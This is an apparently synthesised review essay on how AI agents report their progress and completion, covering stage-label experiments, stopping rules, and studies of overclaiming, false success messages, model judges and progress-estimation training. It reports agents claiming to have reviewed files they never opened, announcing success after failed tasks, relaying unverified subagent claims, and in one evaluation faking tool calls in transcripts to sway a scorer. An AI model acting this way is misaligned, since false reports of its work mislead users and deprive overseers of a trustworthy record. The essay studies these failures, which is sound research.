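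An older experiment also suggests that a separate question makes reporting easier. In *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason*, Bishop, Li and colleagues (2024) had an agent operate phone apps and asked it at every step, in prompts used for nothing else, what it had done so far and whether the task was complete. Human annotators rated its accounts of progress correct 87 per cent of the time and its answers about completion correct 97 per cent of the time. The agent used PaLM 2, a much older model than GPT-5.5, but it didn't have to choose between reporting and acting, and it could describe its progress in words rather than pick a label. However, most steps in a task come before completion, so an agent that always answered "not done" would also score fairly high on the completion question.

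### Forgetting to report

A model might be able to identify the current stage and still omit the label because it fails to apply the instruction at the right point. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment, which differs from remembering the intention when asked. A person who plans to buy milk on the way home may drive past the shop, yet recall the plan at once if someone asks.

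Mittal (2026) looked for something similar in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*. Three models received a request with a formatting rule, such as a required closing phrase, sometimes with other problems to solve in the same reply. The extra work reduced compliance by up to about 20 percentage points. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the reply, by up to 50 points, and hardly fell for rules such as never using a comma. Mittal's explanation is that a ban on commas applies at every token, whereas a closing phrase is due only after hundreds of tokens about something else. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the individual figures are rough.

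A stage label also belongs at the end of a reply, so forgetting is a plausible explanation for missing reports. If so, reminders should help a great deal, as they did in Mittal's experiment, where compliance rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. The version with the reminder also stated the rule more prominently and dropped the original writing task, so the reminder may not account for the whole increase. In StageIF, a reminder at the end of the prompt cut missing reports from 25 to 17 per cent of replies at the two points where an action was pending, but about half of the replies there still had a tool call in place of the report. Forgetting may therefore explain some of the missing labels, but it doesn't explain the tool calls, which were the most common failure.

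The best results in StageIF also came at the end of the task, farthest from the instruction, where a model that gradually forgot it should have done worst. Six of nine models had clearly not forgotten about labels, because they always added one after the task was complete and the user had said thanks, when no further label was due.

Adding labels that aren't due fits a wider pattern in research on delayed instructions, in which prompting a model to act more often also makes it act at the wrong time. In Liu and Gabriel's *PM-Bench* (2026), agents go through a simulated week in which they have to do things like take medication at 21:00. The score, known as F1, is

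F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts actions done when due, FP actions done when not due, and FN missed actions. The best setup scored 65.1 per cent. It let the agent decide whether to receive regular prompts to check for new information. A fixed prompt every 30 simulated minutes helped agents notice hidden cues, but it also caused many false alarms and lowered the score to 57.8 per cent.

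Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in *TriggerBench*, where the user never asks for a reminder. For example, the user might mention putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi and much later say they have arrived. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, gave the warning in 98 per cent of the simplest cases. But when the danger had already passed, it correctly stayed silent only 44 per cent of the time. Models could answer direct questions about such facts almost perfectly in transcripts of up to 100,000 tokens, but their ability to act on them unprompted declined as the transcripts grew. So a model's failure to report something is weak evidence that it lacks the information.

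Reasoning didn't solve the problem in StageIF either. In the four models where the researchers could confirm that it was switched on, it changed the score before completion by −12.5 to +7.5 points, while the gaps were 52 to 88 points. In one model, missing reports fell from 37 to 21 per cent of replies, but tool calls rose from 21 to 40 per cent. This was a limited test, because the reasoning averaged only 114 to 218 characters, about two or three sentences.

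### Acting instead of reporting

A preference for acting would explain more of the StageIF results. The model makes a tool call while that is the obvious next step, and reports once nothing is left to do. Wang and colleagues compared three reporting duties on the same transcripts, including a marker due only in the final reply and a stage label like those in the main experiment. Nine models produced the marker 99.0 per cent of the time, but before the end of the task they got the stage label right only 43.7 per cent of the time. Timing explains most of this gap, because they got the label right 97.8 per cent of the time on finished tasks.

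The third duty was to end each reply with an ordinary sentence saying whether the task was still in progress or complete. The models always did this correctly on finished tasks, but they did so only 43.7 per cent of the time across all four stages, or about 25 per cent for the three earlier ones. The main difficulty therefore can't be producing machine-readable labels or choosing between four stages, since this duty required only an ordinary sentence and a choice between two options.

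Requiring models to report their current stage might push them towards tool calls, because a tool call needs no label. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the requirement. Two of the nine models still wrote to the user at only 55 and 51 per cent of the points before completion, and requiring a label lowered those rates by 16 and 10 percentage points. Six others showed no clear change. The preference for tool calls therefore existed even without the requirement.

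Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a possible internal basis for such a preference, which they describe in *To Call or Not to Call*. They tested six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on requests where the right response was sometimes to call a tool and sometimes not. The models mostly called tools when they should, but often also did so when they should have asked for missing information first. From the hidden state just before the reply, the researchers extracted features associated with calling and with not calling. They subtracted the average strength of the second group from that of the first to get a margin m, then fitted the model

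P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. If the choice depended only on which group was stronger, β₀ would be zero, and a model with evenly balanced features would call a tool half the time. In all six models β₀ was positive, so they favoured a call even when the features were balanced. Shifting the hidden states to cancel this bias made five of the models 4 to 17 percentage points more accurate in cases that needed no call, with little harm to the others. These models are much smaller than most of those in StageIF, and none of them had to report a stage. The study makes a general bias towards tool calls more plausible, but it doesn't show that such a bias caused the missing reports.

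In a parallel case with simulated robots, *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) required agents that saw only camera images to reach a goal and then end the episode with a correct report. Models that reached the goal about equally often differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in how often they also reported it correctly. One often reached the goal and kept going. The agents received no signal that an action had worked, so some may not have noticed that they had finished.

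If acting competes with reporting, models should report more often when they can't act. Wang and colleagues tested this at the point where one step is done and one remains. They removed the tool for the remaining step and added a note that another system would handle it. Reports rose from 31 to 76 per cent of replies, as predicted, but most of the new reports were wrong. False claims that the user's task was complete rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent of replies.

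The note may have changed how the models interpreted "completed". If another system is responsible for the remaining step, the agent has nothing left to do. The instructions define the label as meaning that the task is finished, without specifying whether that means the whole task or only the agent's part. In a follow-up that tested the two changes separately, each increased false reports of completion. Removing the tool also raised the rate of correct reports by 0.3 to 18.7 points, depending on the model. A preference for acting can therefore help explain whether a model reports a stage, but not which stage it reports.

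### Stopping rules that rely on the report

If a harness uses the model's stage reports to decide when to stop, a model that reports completion too early will leave the task unfinished. Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 popular frameworks for building agents and found that 13 normally stop on a signal from the model. Few of them look for a written label. More often, they stop or hand control back to the user when the model replies without calling a tool, so even an accurate mid-task progress update can end the run. OpenHands, a coding agent they examined, records any reply without a tool call as a finished task, though it has a separate status for agents that get stuck.

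A comparison of three stopping rules had eight models carry out the 12 scenarios from start to finish, with six runs of each. The first rule ended the session if a required label was missing or the model reported completion. The second ignored labels and returned control to the simulated user when the model replied without a tool call. Under the third, the harness checked the environment state and prompted the model to continue if work remained.

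| Stopping rule | Tasks completed | Ended by a missing label | Ended by a false claim of completion | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage label | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| No tool call | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Environment state | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

A run counts as stalled if the agent handed control back to a user who had nothing to add. Under the first rule, missing labels did much more damage than false ones, partly because the rule is strict. A harness could request a missing label instead of ending the session.

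The 13-point difference between the first two rules also depends heavily on Qwen3.5-35B, which completed 2 of its 72 runs under the label rule and 51 under the other. Without that model, the average difference would be about 5 points. In contrast, Qwen3.5-122B did 25 points worse without the label rule. Only the first setup included reporting instructions, which may themselves affect performance.

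The third rule did best, but the wording of the harness's message mattered as much as the rule. The 81.1 per cent comes from runs in which the harness told the model to use default values for anything it didn't know, as the simulated user did under the other two rules. Without this instruction, the models completed only 40.8 per cent of the tasks, no more than under the label rule. Checking the environment state kept the harness from stopping too early, but it didn't give the agents the information they were waiting for.

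*Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which a check that the agent can't alter determines whether the work is complete. It adds that such a check can also accept unfinished work, so developers need to measure how often that happens.

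## Saying the task is finished when it is not

An agent that stops usually tells the user what it has done. Suppose the agent moving the company's files reports that the migration is finished, and that it copied the files, compared them with the originals and switched the programs over. There are three things to check this against:

| Standard | How the report could be false |
|---|---|
| The agent's transcript | The agent never ran the comparison |
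| The environment state | The agent ran every command, but some files never reached the new server |
| The assigned goal | Every command worked, but the user wanted the whole company's files moved and the agent moved one department's |

An agent overclaims when it reports work that the transcript shows it didn't do. It makes a false completion when it says it has finished but the state of the environment contradicts this. An agent can make a false completion without overclaiming if it ran a copy that failed silently and assumed it had worked. It can also overclaim about a finished task, for example by saying it did a comparison that a colleague did. Checking a claim against the assigned goal is hardest, because users rarely write down everything that would count as success.

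### File reviews that skip files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checked agents' reports against transcripts. In their test, OverclaimBench, twelve models reviewed collections of files in five scenarios. Two involved documents (planning a software team's work and vetting mathematical proofs) and three involved code (a security audit, an infrastructure review and a release decision). The files fitted within every model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. Each model did each scenario 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This gave 1,140 runs.

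A program worked out which files each agent had opened. It counted a file if a single line unique to that file appeared in a tool result, so a search that returned one line was enough. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 runs, or 67.9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each of these final reports alongside the list of missed files and classified it:

| What the report said about the gap | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
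|---|---|---|
| Admitted it | 152 | 19.6% |
| Left it out | 213 | 27.5% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it either hid the gap or falsely claimed a complete review. By this definition, 80.4 per cent of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading, ranging from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Only the false claims are strictly overclaims. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in 54. Opus 5 had 61 incomplete runs, and all 36 of its misleading reports made a false claim.

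The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each scenario. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8 per cent, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. So finding defects depends on reading the files. Agents reported 83.2 per cent of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence, and 1.8 per cent of the others. The false claim does harm because it gives the user no reason to look again.

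In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are further model runs that do part of the work and report back. Requiring subagents increased the share of reviews that covered every file. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, misleading reports became more common for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100 per cent for the GPT models. The two conditions left different sets of incomplete reviews, so this doesn't show that delegation makes an agent less honest. Delegation may have completed the easy reviews and left those in which the main agent was least able to notice a gap.

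Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary work. But the measure is also lenient, since in 17.8 per cent of the runs where the model opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

### Success messages after failed tasks

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, judged success by the environment state. Of 9,876 published τ²-bench runs by eight model families, 1,730 failed the benchmark's own check. Advani searched the closing messages of these failed runs for typical phrases, counting a message such as "the reservation has been successfully cancelled" as a false success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human as an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear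 cases. Human labels agreed with the method on 91.5 per cent of a sample of 200.

False successes made up 45 to 48 per cent of the failures in the airline and retail sections, or about one run in ten overall. In telecom they made up only 3 per cent of failures. Advani suggests this is because the telecom customer can look at the phone and say whether it works. That would also fit GPT-6 Astra's tendency not to report completion in telecom until the customer had confirmed it. But the sections differ in other ways. If more of the failed telecom conversations end in a transfer to a human, the method will count more honest failures there, whatever the customer can see.

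Advani found a higher rate on AppWorld, where agents handle email, payments and music through software commands and then write "success" or "fail" to a database. Among the failed runs where the agent wrote a status, 75.8 per cent were marked "success". The study used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two always wrote "success" when they finished.

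### Finishing and deciding to stop

A single success rate can hide both false reports and missing ones. Chen and colleagues therefore gave their simulated robots two scores. Let W be 1 if the goal state holds at the end of an episode, and R be 1 if the agent's final report matches that state. Each is otherwise 0. Then

B = W × R

and the average of W − B is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but did not correctly report it.

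This gap was 22.5 percentage points for InternVL3.5-38B, which reached the goal in 399 of 1,000 episodes and ran out of steps without reporting in 201 of those. It was only 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4, but that model rarely finished the task and made false reports in 69.9 per cent of its episodes. The gap does not include false reports about unfinished tasks. Among the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, correct reports came on average within two steps of reaching the goal, so the missing reports were not merely late.

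### Work that doesn't reach the goal

An agent can do everything it says it did and still not achieve what the user wanted. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to attract more sign-ups. After each edit, a program on a network the agent couldn't reach calculated how many simulated visitors would sign up. They compared three rules for deciding whether to keep an edit: trust the agent, trust a stronger model acting as judge, or trust the sign-up count. They ran each rule three times, with six edits per run, for 54 edits in total.

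The agent claimed that each of these edits would raise sign-ups, but 56 per cent of them did not. In one run under the first rule, the agent removed unnecessary steps and wrote a clearer landing page, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three edits. It then added social-proof copy, an email box and a testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91, although the log listed six improvements.

The agent made these claims before anyone had measured the results, so they were forecasts, and an agent told to raise sign-ups will naturally give a hopeful reason for each edit. The study is also a small pilot with one agent model, but it does show how a record can list many reported successes while the agent moves further from its goal.

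A second task listed five requirements that anyone could check in the files, but the agent kept polishing the text after it had met them all. An outside measurement can also differ from the goal. In the first task, removing email verification increased sign-ups, and the program counted this as progress, although the site's owner might not want unverified accounts.

### Why model judges miss false claims

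Companies often use one model to check another's work. In Park and Choi's first task, the judging model read the files and the edit but not the sign-up count. Of the edits it accepted, 44 per cent lowered sign-ups, and it rejected 37.5 per cent of the real improvements. It made no mistakes on the task with five visible requirements. Park and Choi conclude that the judge's access to the relevant facts matters more than its quality.

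Advani's judges did badly even though the conversations they read included the results of the agent's tool calls. Advani scored the judges by the probability that a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best score across five models and several prompts was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

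The confident wording of the closing messages seems to be part of the reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated failed runs that claimed success as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than honest failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the closing message. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, but it had learned from labelled examples. Its score fell to 0.70 or below when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

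Advani reports that judges failed on AppWorld too, with a best score of 0.54, but this is weak evidence because the test compared false successes with honest failures. A perfect judge would recognise both as failures and so score about 0.5.

The judge in OverclaimBench had an easier task than any of these because it received the list of missed files and only had to determine what the report said about them.

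### What developers report

The best-known early case is OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In April 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version. Smyth and colleagues cite this investigation as evidence of agents claiming actions they never took. They report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts during training. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure.

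Developers now look for such claims themselves. Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each release. Smyth and colleagues note that the cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding. According to a company blog post by Digital Applied (2026), the Claude Fable 5 card reports that the model summarised code work dishonestly 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on another release, also found honesty much improved, especially in agentic work.

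These figures probably don't measure general honesty, since Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench. A model can probably become honest about one kind of work and remain unreliable about another, particularly when the work is long and tedious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also mentions a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

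### Losing track or never checking

These counts don't show why an agent made a false claim. It may have been wrong about its place in the task, had no idea and guessed, or had the right information and reported something else.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If they made false claims because they lost count of the files, such claims should have been most common in nearly complete reviews. In Chen and colleagues' robot tests, 65 to 88 per cent of false reports of success, depending on the model, came when the agent had made no progress. In AppWorld, agents falsely reported success in 88 per cent of their failures on the easiest tasks, the highest share, and 70 per cent on the hardest. One would expect the reverse if agents lost their place in long procedures.

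An agent might still completely lose track of which files it has opened, rather than be off by a file or two. Researchers could test this by showing the agent, just before its final report, a list of the files it had opened. If the false claims disappeared, missing information probably caused them.

Some agents seem to give inconsistent answers about whether they are finished, even when the context is the same. *CANDID* (2026) describes a method for agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the agent proposes to stop, the harness samples more actions from the same context and lets it stop only if all of them are also to stop. This prevented more premature stops than a majority vote did, so sometimes most of the samples must have been to stop while at least one continued the task.

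Failure to check is a better supported explanation for false claims of completion than miscounting. It would appear in a transcript as a claim to have finished with no inspection after the last action. On AppWorld, the sequences that best predicted a false success consisted largely of commands that read information and changed nothing, followed by a claim to have finished. Honest failures more often contained repeated attempts to make a change. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success on τ²-bench, 79 per cent of its failures, and Advani found that it tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Models can also skip the check when they delegate. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

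More information doesn't always fix the problem. Chen and colleagues told their agents when an object was out of reach or a path was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points and its episodes without any report rose by 8.5 points. GPT-5.4 still made false reports in more than half of its episodes.

Not checking explains why an agent doesn't know whether the work is done, but not why it sounds certain, since it could say it hasn't checked.

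### Training that rewards looking finished

Training could produce that confidence. If a grader sees only the final report, a convincing claim of success may score as high as real success, and an honest report of unfinished work may score lower. Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training could lead to false claims. Such claims may have fooled graders and been reinforced as a result. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on harder tasks.

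Training records could separate the two, because only the first requires false claims to have earned rewards. To test the whole explanation directly, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a grader that reads only the report and one with a grader that compares the report with the transcript. Smyth and colleagues say that testing the explanation was beyond the scope of their work. The main evidence at present is OpenAI's account of o3. It is informative because OpenAI could see how it trained the model, but it covers only one model.

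OpenAI's remedy doesn't seem to have solved the problem. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after it, falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4 per cent of their incomplete runs. Perhaps training on impossible tasks teaches a model to admit that something can't be done, but these file reviews were possible and the agents just hadn't finished them. The remedy may still have lowered the rate, though we can't tell without a test of the same models before and after the change.

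Evidence is mixed on how task difficulty affects false claims of completion. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR finding that cheating was concentrated on its hardest tasks. This fits the training explanation, because harder tasks take more work to complete but no more work to claim as complete. AppWorld showed the opposite trend, but its figure is a share of failures, and an agent that fails an easy task may be unusual.

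### A looser meaning of "done"

An agent may also use "done" to mean that it has stopped, or that it has finished its own part. The clearest examples are the two AppWorld designs that always wrote "success" on finishing, whatever the result. Chen and colleagues say that their robots may have used the report as a default way to end an episode, and that their test can't distinguish this from a real misjudgement. The rise in completion reports when Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool also fits this explanation.

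This explanation works less well for OverclaimBench. An agent that searches for likely problems and then calls its review finished may mean something less thorough by "review". That could account for many of the reports that didn't mention what the agent had left unread. But Smyth and colleagues counted a claim as false only if the agent said it had read files in full and had not opened at least one of them. A looser meaning of "done" would not make that claim true. To test the explanation, researchers could define completion in the prompt, or ask for a list of unopened files, and see whether the false claims stop.

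### Evidence of deceit

A false claim is a lie only if the agent had the truth available and said something else in order to mislead. OverclaimBench deliberately does not judge whether this was so. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* distinguishes cases where a coding agent reports that something works when it couldn't test it from cases where an error appears in a tool result and the agent leaves it out while claiming success. In the second kind of case, the information was in the transcript, although the model may have failed to use it.

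*Why do models task game* sets up a sharper test, in which an agent has to make a chart render in under 150 milliseconds without spoiling its appearance. The agent can measure both with a script, but the automatic checks on submitted work cover neither. If the agent runs the script, sees that the chart fails and still marks the work as ready, the reason can't be that it didn't check, though it might have a looser idea of what "ready" means.

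Tampering with the record is stronger evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. According to Smyth and colleagues' summary of METR's investigation, agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts tested ways of altering them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. An agent has little reason to fake a tool call except to influence what a reader will believe. These agents were trying to manipulate a score, so their behaviour is weak evidence of why another agent claims to have read a file it never opened. But a transcript is a reliable check on an agent's claims only if the agent cannot alter it.

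## Whether progress reports and written records help the work

Progress reports could help the agent as well as the user if working out what is done and what is left leads the agent to choose better actions. But a wrong estimate could mislead the agent. A written record carries a similar risk, because an agent that relies on it will also act on any errors in it.

### Asking for progress before each action

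*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot on WebShop, a shopping test in which an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-5.1 attempted the same 256 purchases under several conditions. In the baseline, the agent just chose an action at each turn. In the other conditions, it first estimated its progress as a percentage and gave a short reason, and the harness added both to the prompt for the next action.

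In one condition, the agent gave the percentage without seeing any examples. In another, it first saw two examples of successful purchases by the same model. The model had reviewed each purchase afterward, knowing it had succeeded, and had written down how far along the purchase was at each point. A control used the same examples with random percentages and made-up reasons.

| Progress estimate before each action | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | GPT-5.1 |
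|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 42.8% |
| Asked for directly | 53.5% | 36.3% |
| After examples annotated in hindsight | 59.6% | 47.3% |
| After the same examples with random annotations | 57.8% | 45.3% |

When asked directly for its progress, DeepSeek succeeded at about 10 fewer of the 256 purchases, and GPT-5.1 at about 17 fewer. In one case, the agent asked directly treated a colour as already selected when the page only offered it as an option, and estimated its progress at 80 per cent. After the same actions and observations, the agent with hindsight examples described the colour as available and estimated 45 per cent. The two then made different purchases. A wrong progress report can cause a skipped step, because an agent that thinks it has already chosen the colour has no reason to choose it.

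In another control, the harness assigned a random progress percentage at each step and had the model write a reason for it. This also lowered success, so some of the harm from asking the model directly about its progress may come from showing the agent any unreliable estimate.

The benefit of hindsight is less certain. Examples with random annotations also beat the baseline, by 0.4 points for DeepSeek and 2.5 for GPT-5.1, so seeing two successful purchases may have helped on its own. The hindsight annotations added about 2 more points, or roughly five purchases per model. When estimating its progress, an agent asked directly saw the whole conversation, including its earlier estimates, while an agent with examples saw only the task, the current page and the examples. The agent with examples may also have done better partly because it couldn't see its earlier mistakes, as in Sinha and colleagues'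 running-total experiment.

Three small Qwen2.5 models gave less consistent results. The 7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 14.1 to 10.9 per cent when it was asked directly and rose to 23.8 per cent with hindsight examples. The 3-billion-parameter model's rate instead rose from 12.5 to 16.4 per cent when it was asked directly and fell to 10.6 per cent with hindsight examples. Random percentages also gave 16.4 per cent, so this model's improvement can't have come from knowing its position.

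Ma and colleagues did not establish how accurate any of the pilot's estimates were. Mistakes like the one in the colour case could plausibly explain the harm, but the pilot doesn't show how often they happened. It also doesn't show that agents with hindsight examples succeeded because they had a better idea of where they were in the task.

### Training on hindsight

The same researchers then built a training method, RePro, around hindsight:

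1. They take successful runs by agents that have already been trained, have DeepSeek-V4 write hindsight estimates for every step, and fine-tune the model on the result. This warm-up teaches it the format.
2. The agent attempts a task and gives a progress estimate before each action.
3. When the attempt ends, the harness tells the agent whether it succeeded and shows it the list of its actions and estimates. The agent then reassesses its progress at every step.
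4. The agent receives a reward for the outcome and smaller rewards based on the two sets of estimates. Training makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely.

Let e(t) be the estimate the agent made before action t, h(t) its hindsight estimate for the same point, and T the number of actions, with progress running from 0 to 1. The two main additional rewards for each action are

progress reward = 0.1 × (h(t+1) − h(t))

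agreement reward = (0.2/T) × max(0, 1 − |h(t) − e(t)|)

The last action earns no progress reward. The agent also gets a reward if its estimates rise and fall with the hindsight estimates. It gets a penalty if its estimates don't start at 0, or if they don't end at 1 on a successful run.

Suppose an agent buys a computer mouse in four actions, estimating its progress at 10, 35, 70 and 90 per cent. In hindsight, it revises these to 0, 40, 70 and 100. The progress rewards for the first three actions are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, and the agreement rewards add up to about 0.19. The progress rewards always add up to 0.1 times the difference between the last and first hindsight estimates, so the estimates in between mainly determine how the credit is divided among the actions.

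The table shows average success rates late in training on WebShop, the ALFWorld household tasks and Sokoban. All three columns use the same underlying reinforcement-learning method.

| Task and model size | No progress estimates | Estimates, no hindsight | RePro |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 59.8% | 67.2% | 76.1% |
| WebShop, 3 billion | 63.6% | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 71.8% | 74.7% | 80.5% |
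| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 84.4% | 78.5% | 96.0% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 90.1% | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Sokoban, 4 billion | 76.1% | 74.1% | 81.6% |

Estimates without hindsight helped in four of the six settings, so asking a model for them isn't always harmful once it has trained with them. Ma and colleagues note that these models also wrote longer reasoning, which may have helped whether or not the percentages were right.

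RePro did better in every setting, but part of its advantage comes from the warm-up, in which the model learns from successful runs. On WebShop, an agent that had the warm-up but no rewards for progress scored 4.7 to 6.6 points below RePro, based on the best result from each training run. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the warm-up accounts for more than half of the gain over estimates made without hindsight. In ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model matched RePro's 97.8 per cent when the only addition to its training was a penalty for badly formatted estimates.

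Rewarding the agent's estimates directly was less reliable. It raised success in some settings but lowered it from 78.5 to 65.6 per cent for the smaller model in ALFWorld. An agent can earn that reward by reporting a higher percentage. Hindsight makes this harder, because the agent gives its final estimates knowing whether it succeeded.

These gains don't show that RePro agents know their position better while working. The trained progress bars could be checked against the length of the finished text, but a shopping task has no agreed percentage of completion. Ma and colleagues therefore measured how far apart the estimates were on successful and failed runs. The gap was at most 2 percentage points for the agents without hindsight, and 6, 32 and 19 points for the three sizes of RePro agent. However, the agents without hindsight made their estimates during the task, while the RePro agents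 made theirs afterwards, when they already knew the outcome and had been instructed that the last step of a successful run should be near 100. A fair comparison would use the estimates that both kinds of agent made before each action.

The agreement reward also can't correct a mistake that the agent makes both times. In one run, the agent mistook a Henley T-shirt for a dress shirt, put its progress at 100 per cent and bought the shirt. In another, the agent correctly concluded that it had made no progress, but it never found a suitable product. In WebShop, a program could test the agent's reports more directly by comparing its account of what it has selected with the options it has clicked.

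The choice of progress measure may also matter when researchers train an agent to track its progress. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two measures for a simple household agent. Training on the fraction of time elapsed lowered the agent's success rate from 2.4 to 2.1 per cent, while training on the fraction of steps completed raised it from 2.4 to 3.4 per cent. The success rates are too low for this to be strong evidence.

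### Records outside the model

An agent can also track its place in a task by writing it down. The simplest record is a to-do list in the transcript, where the agent ticks off finished steps. A progress file keeps the same record on disk, where a later session can read it. The harness can keep the record itself. For the file migration, it could store the current step number, show the agent only that step, and move to the next one when a check succeeds.

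Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) explains why long projects need written records. A large program doesn't fit in one context window, so the agent works in sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Opus 4.5 tended to fail in two ways when building web apps across sessions. It tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that a lot was already working, and declare the job done.

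Anthropic has the first session write a list of every feature the finished app needs. The list for a copy of the claude.ai website had over 200 features, each with steps for testing it and initially marked as failing. Later sessions make incremental progress, log what they did and record their code changes in Git, a program for tracking changes. A new session reads the log and the Git history to find out where the project stands. The agent can check whether any features are still failing instead of judging whether the app looks finished. This is a developer's account of its own harness, not a controlled experiment.

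An agent can repeat finished work when its notes are incomplete. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent built on Qwen3-4B choose its own tasks over a series of runs. The harness cleared the agent's conversation after each run, but the agent could save notes to a file. Sometimes it didn't record that it had finished a task, and in the next run it set itself the same task again. It also did this when it recorded the result but not the task. It repeated itself least when encouraged to store the task, the action and the outcome together. These observations are qualitative, with no counts, and come from a small model.

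*Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that tracks a person's progress through tasks such as making tea or assembling a computer. It watches through smart glasses and offers help at each step. A single image is often ambiguous, since putting a tea bag in a mug looks much like steeping it, so the system also gives the model written instructions and a list of the steps completed so far. If the list shows that the tea bag is already in the mug, the next step must be steeping. Without the instructions, the list and short descriptions of hand movements, the model identified the current step 19.8 per cent less accurately. The experiment removed all three together, so it doesn't show how much the list alone helped.

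Zhang and colleagues compared a written record with the full history more directly. Their model watches a video in clips of a few seconds and carries forward only a written list of the task's steps that shows which are complete. They trained another version in the same way on the full video. As recordings of real activities got longer, the version with the full video became less accurate than the one with the record. But even the model with the record identified the person's current step correctly only 32 per cent of the time.

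An agent tracking its own task has an advantage over these systems because its commands and their results appear as text, so it doesn't have to infer them from images. But it can also write false entries about its own work, whereas the person making tea can't influence the assistant's record.

### How a record can go wrong

Each kind of record can fail because it is out of date, because it contains a false entry, or because nobody checks it:

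| Record | Out of date | False entry | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| To-do list in the transcript | The harness shortens the transcript and drops part of the list | The agent ticks off a step it didn't do | The agent continues from the last tick without looking at the results |
| Progress file | A session ends before the agent updates the file | The agent logs a feature as working without testing it | A new session judges the project by its appearance and ignores the file |
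| State held by the harness | Someone changes the environment outside the harness | The harness's check accepts unfinished work | The developer never tests whether the check is reliable |

A record can be wrong if a session ends between a step and its entry. If the agent logs each step after doing it, the next session will repeat the step that was done but not logged. If it logs each step beforehand, the next session will skip the step that was logged but not done. In the migration, repeating the copy wastes three hours, but skipping the comparison could lead the agent to delete the only good copies of some files. Logging a step afterwards is therefore safer if repeating it does no harm. If repeating it could do harm, as with a payment, the agent needs to check the outside system before trying again.

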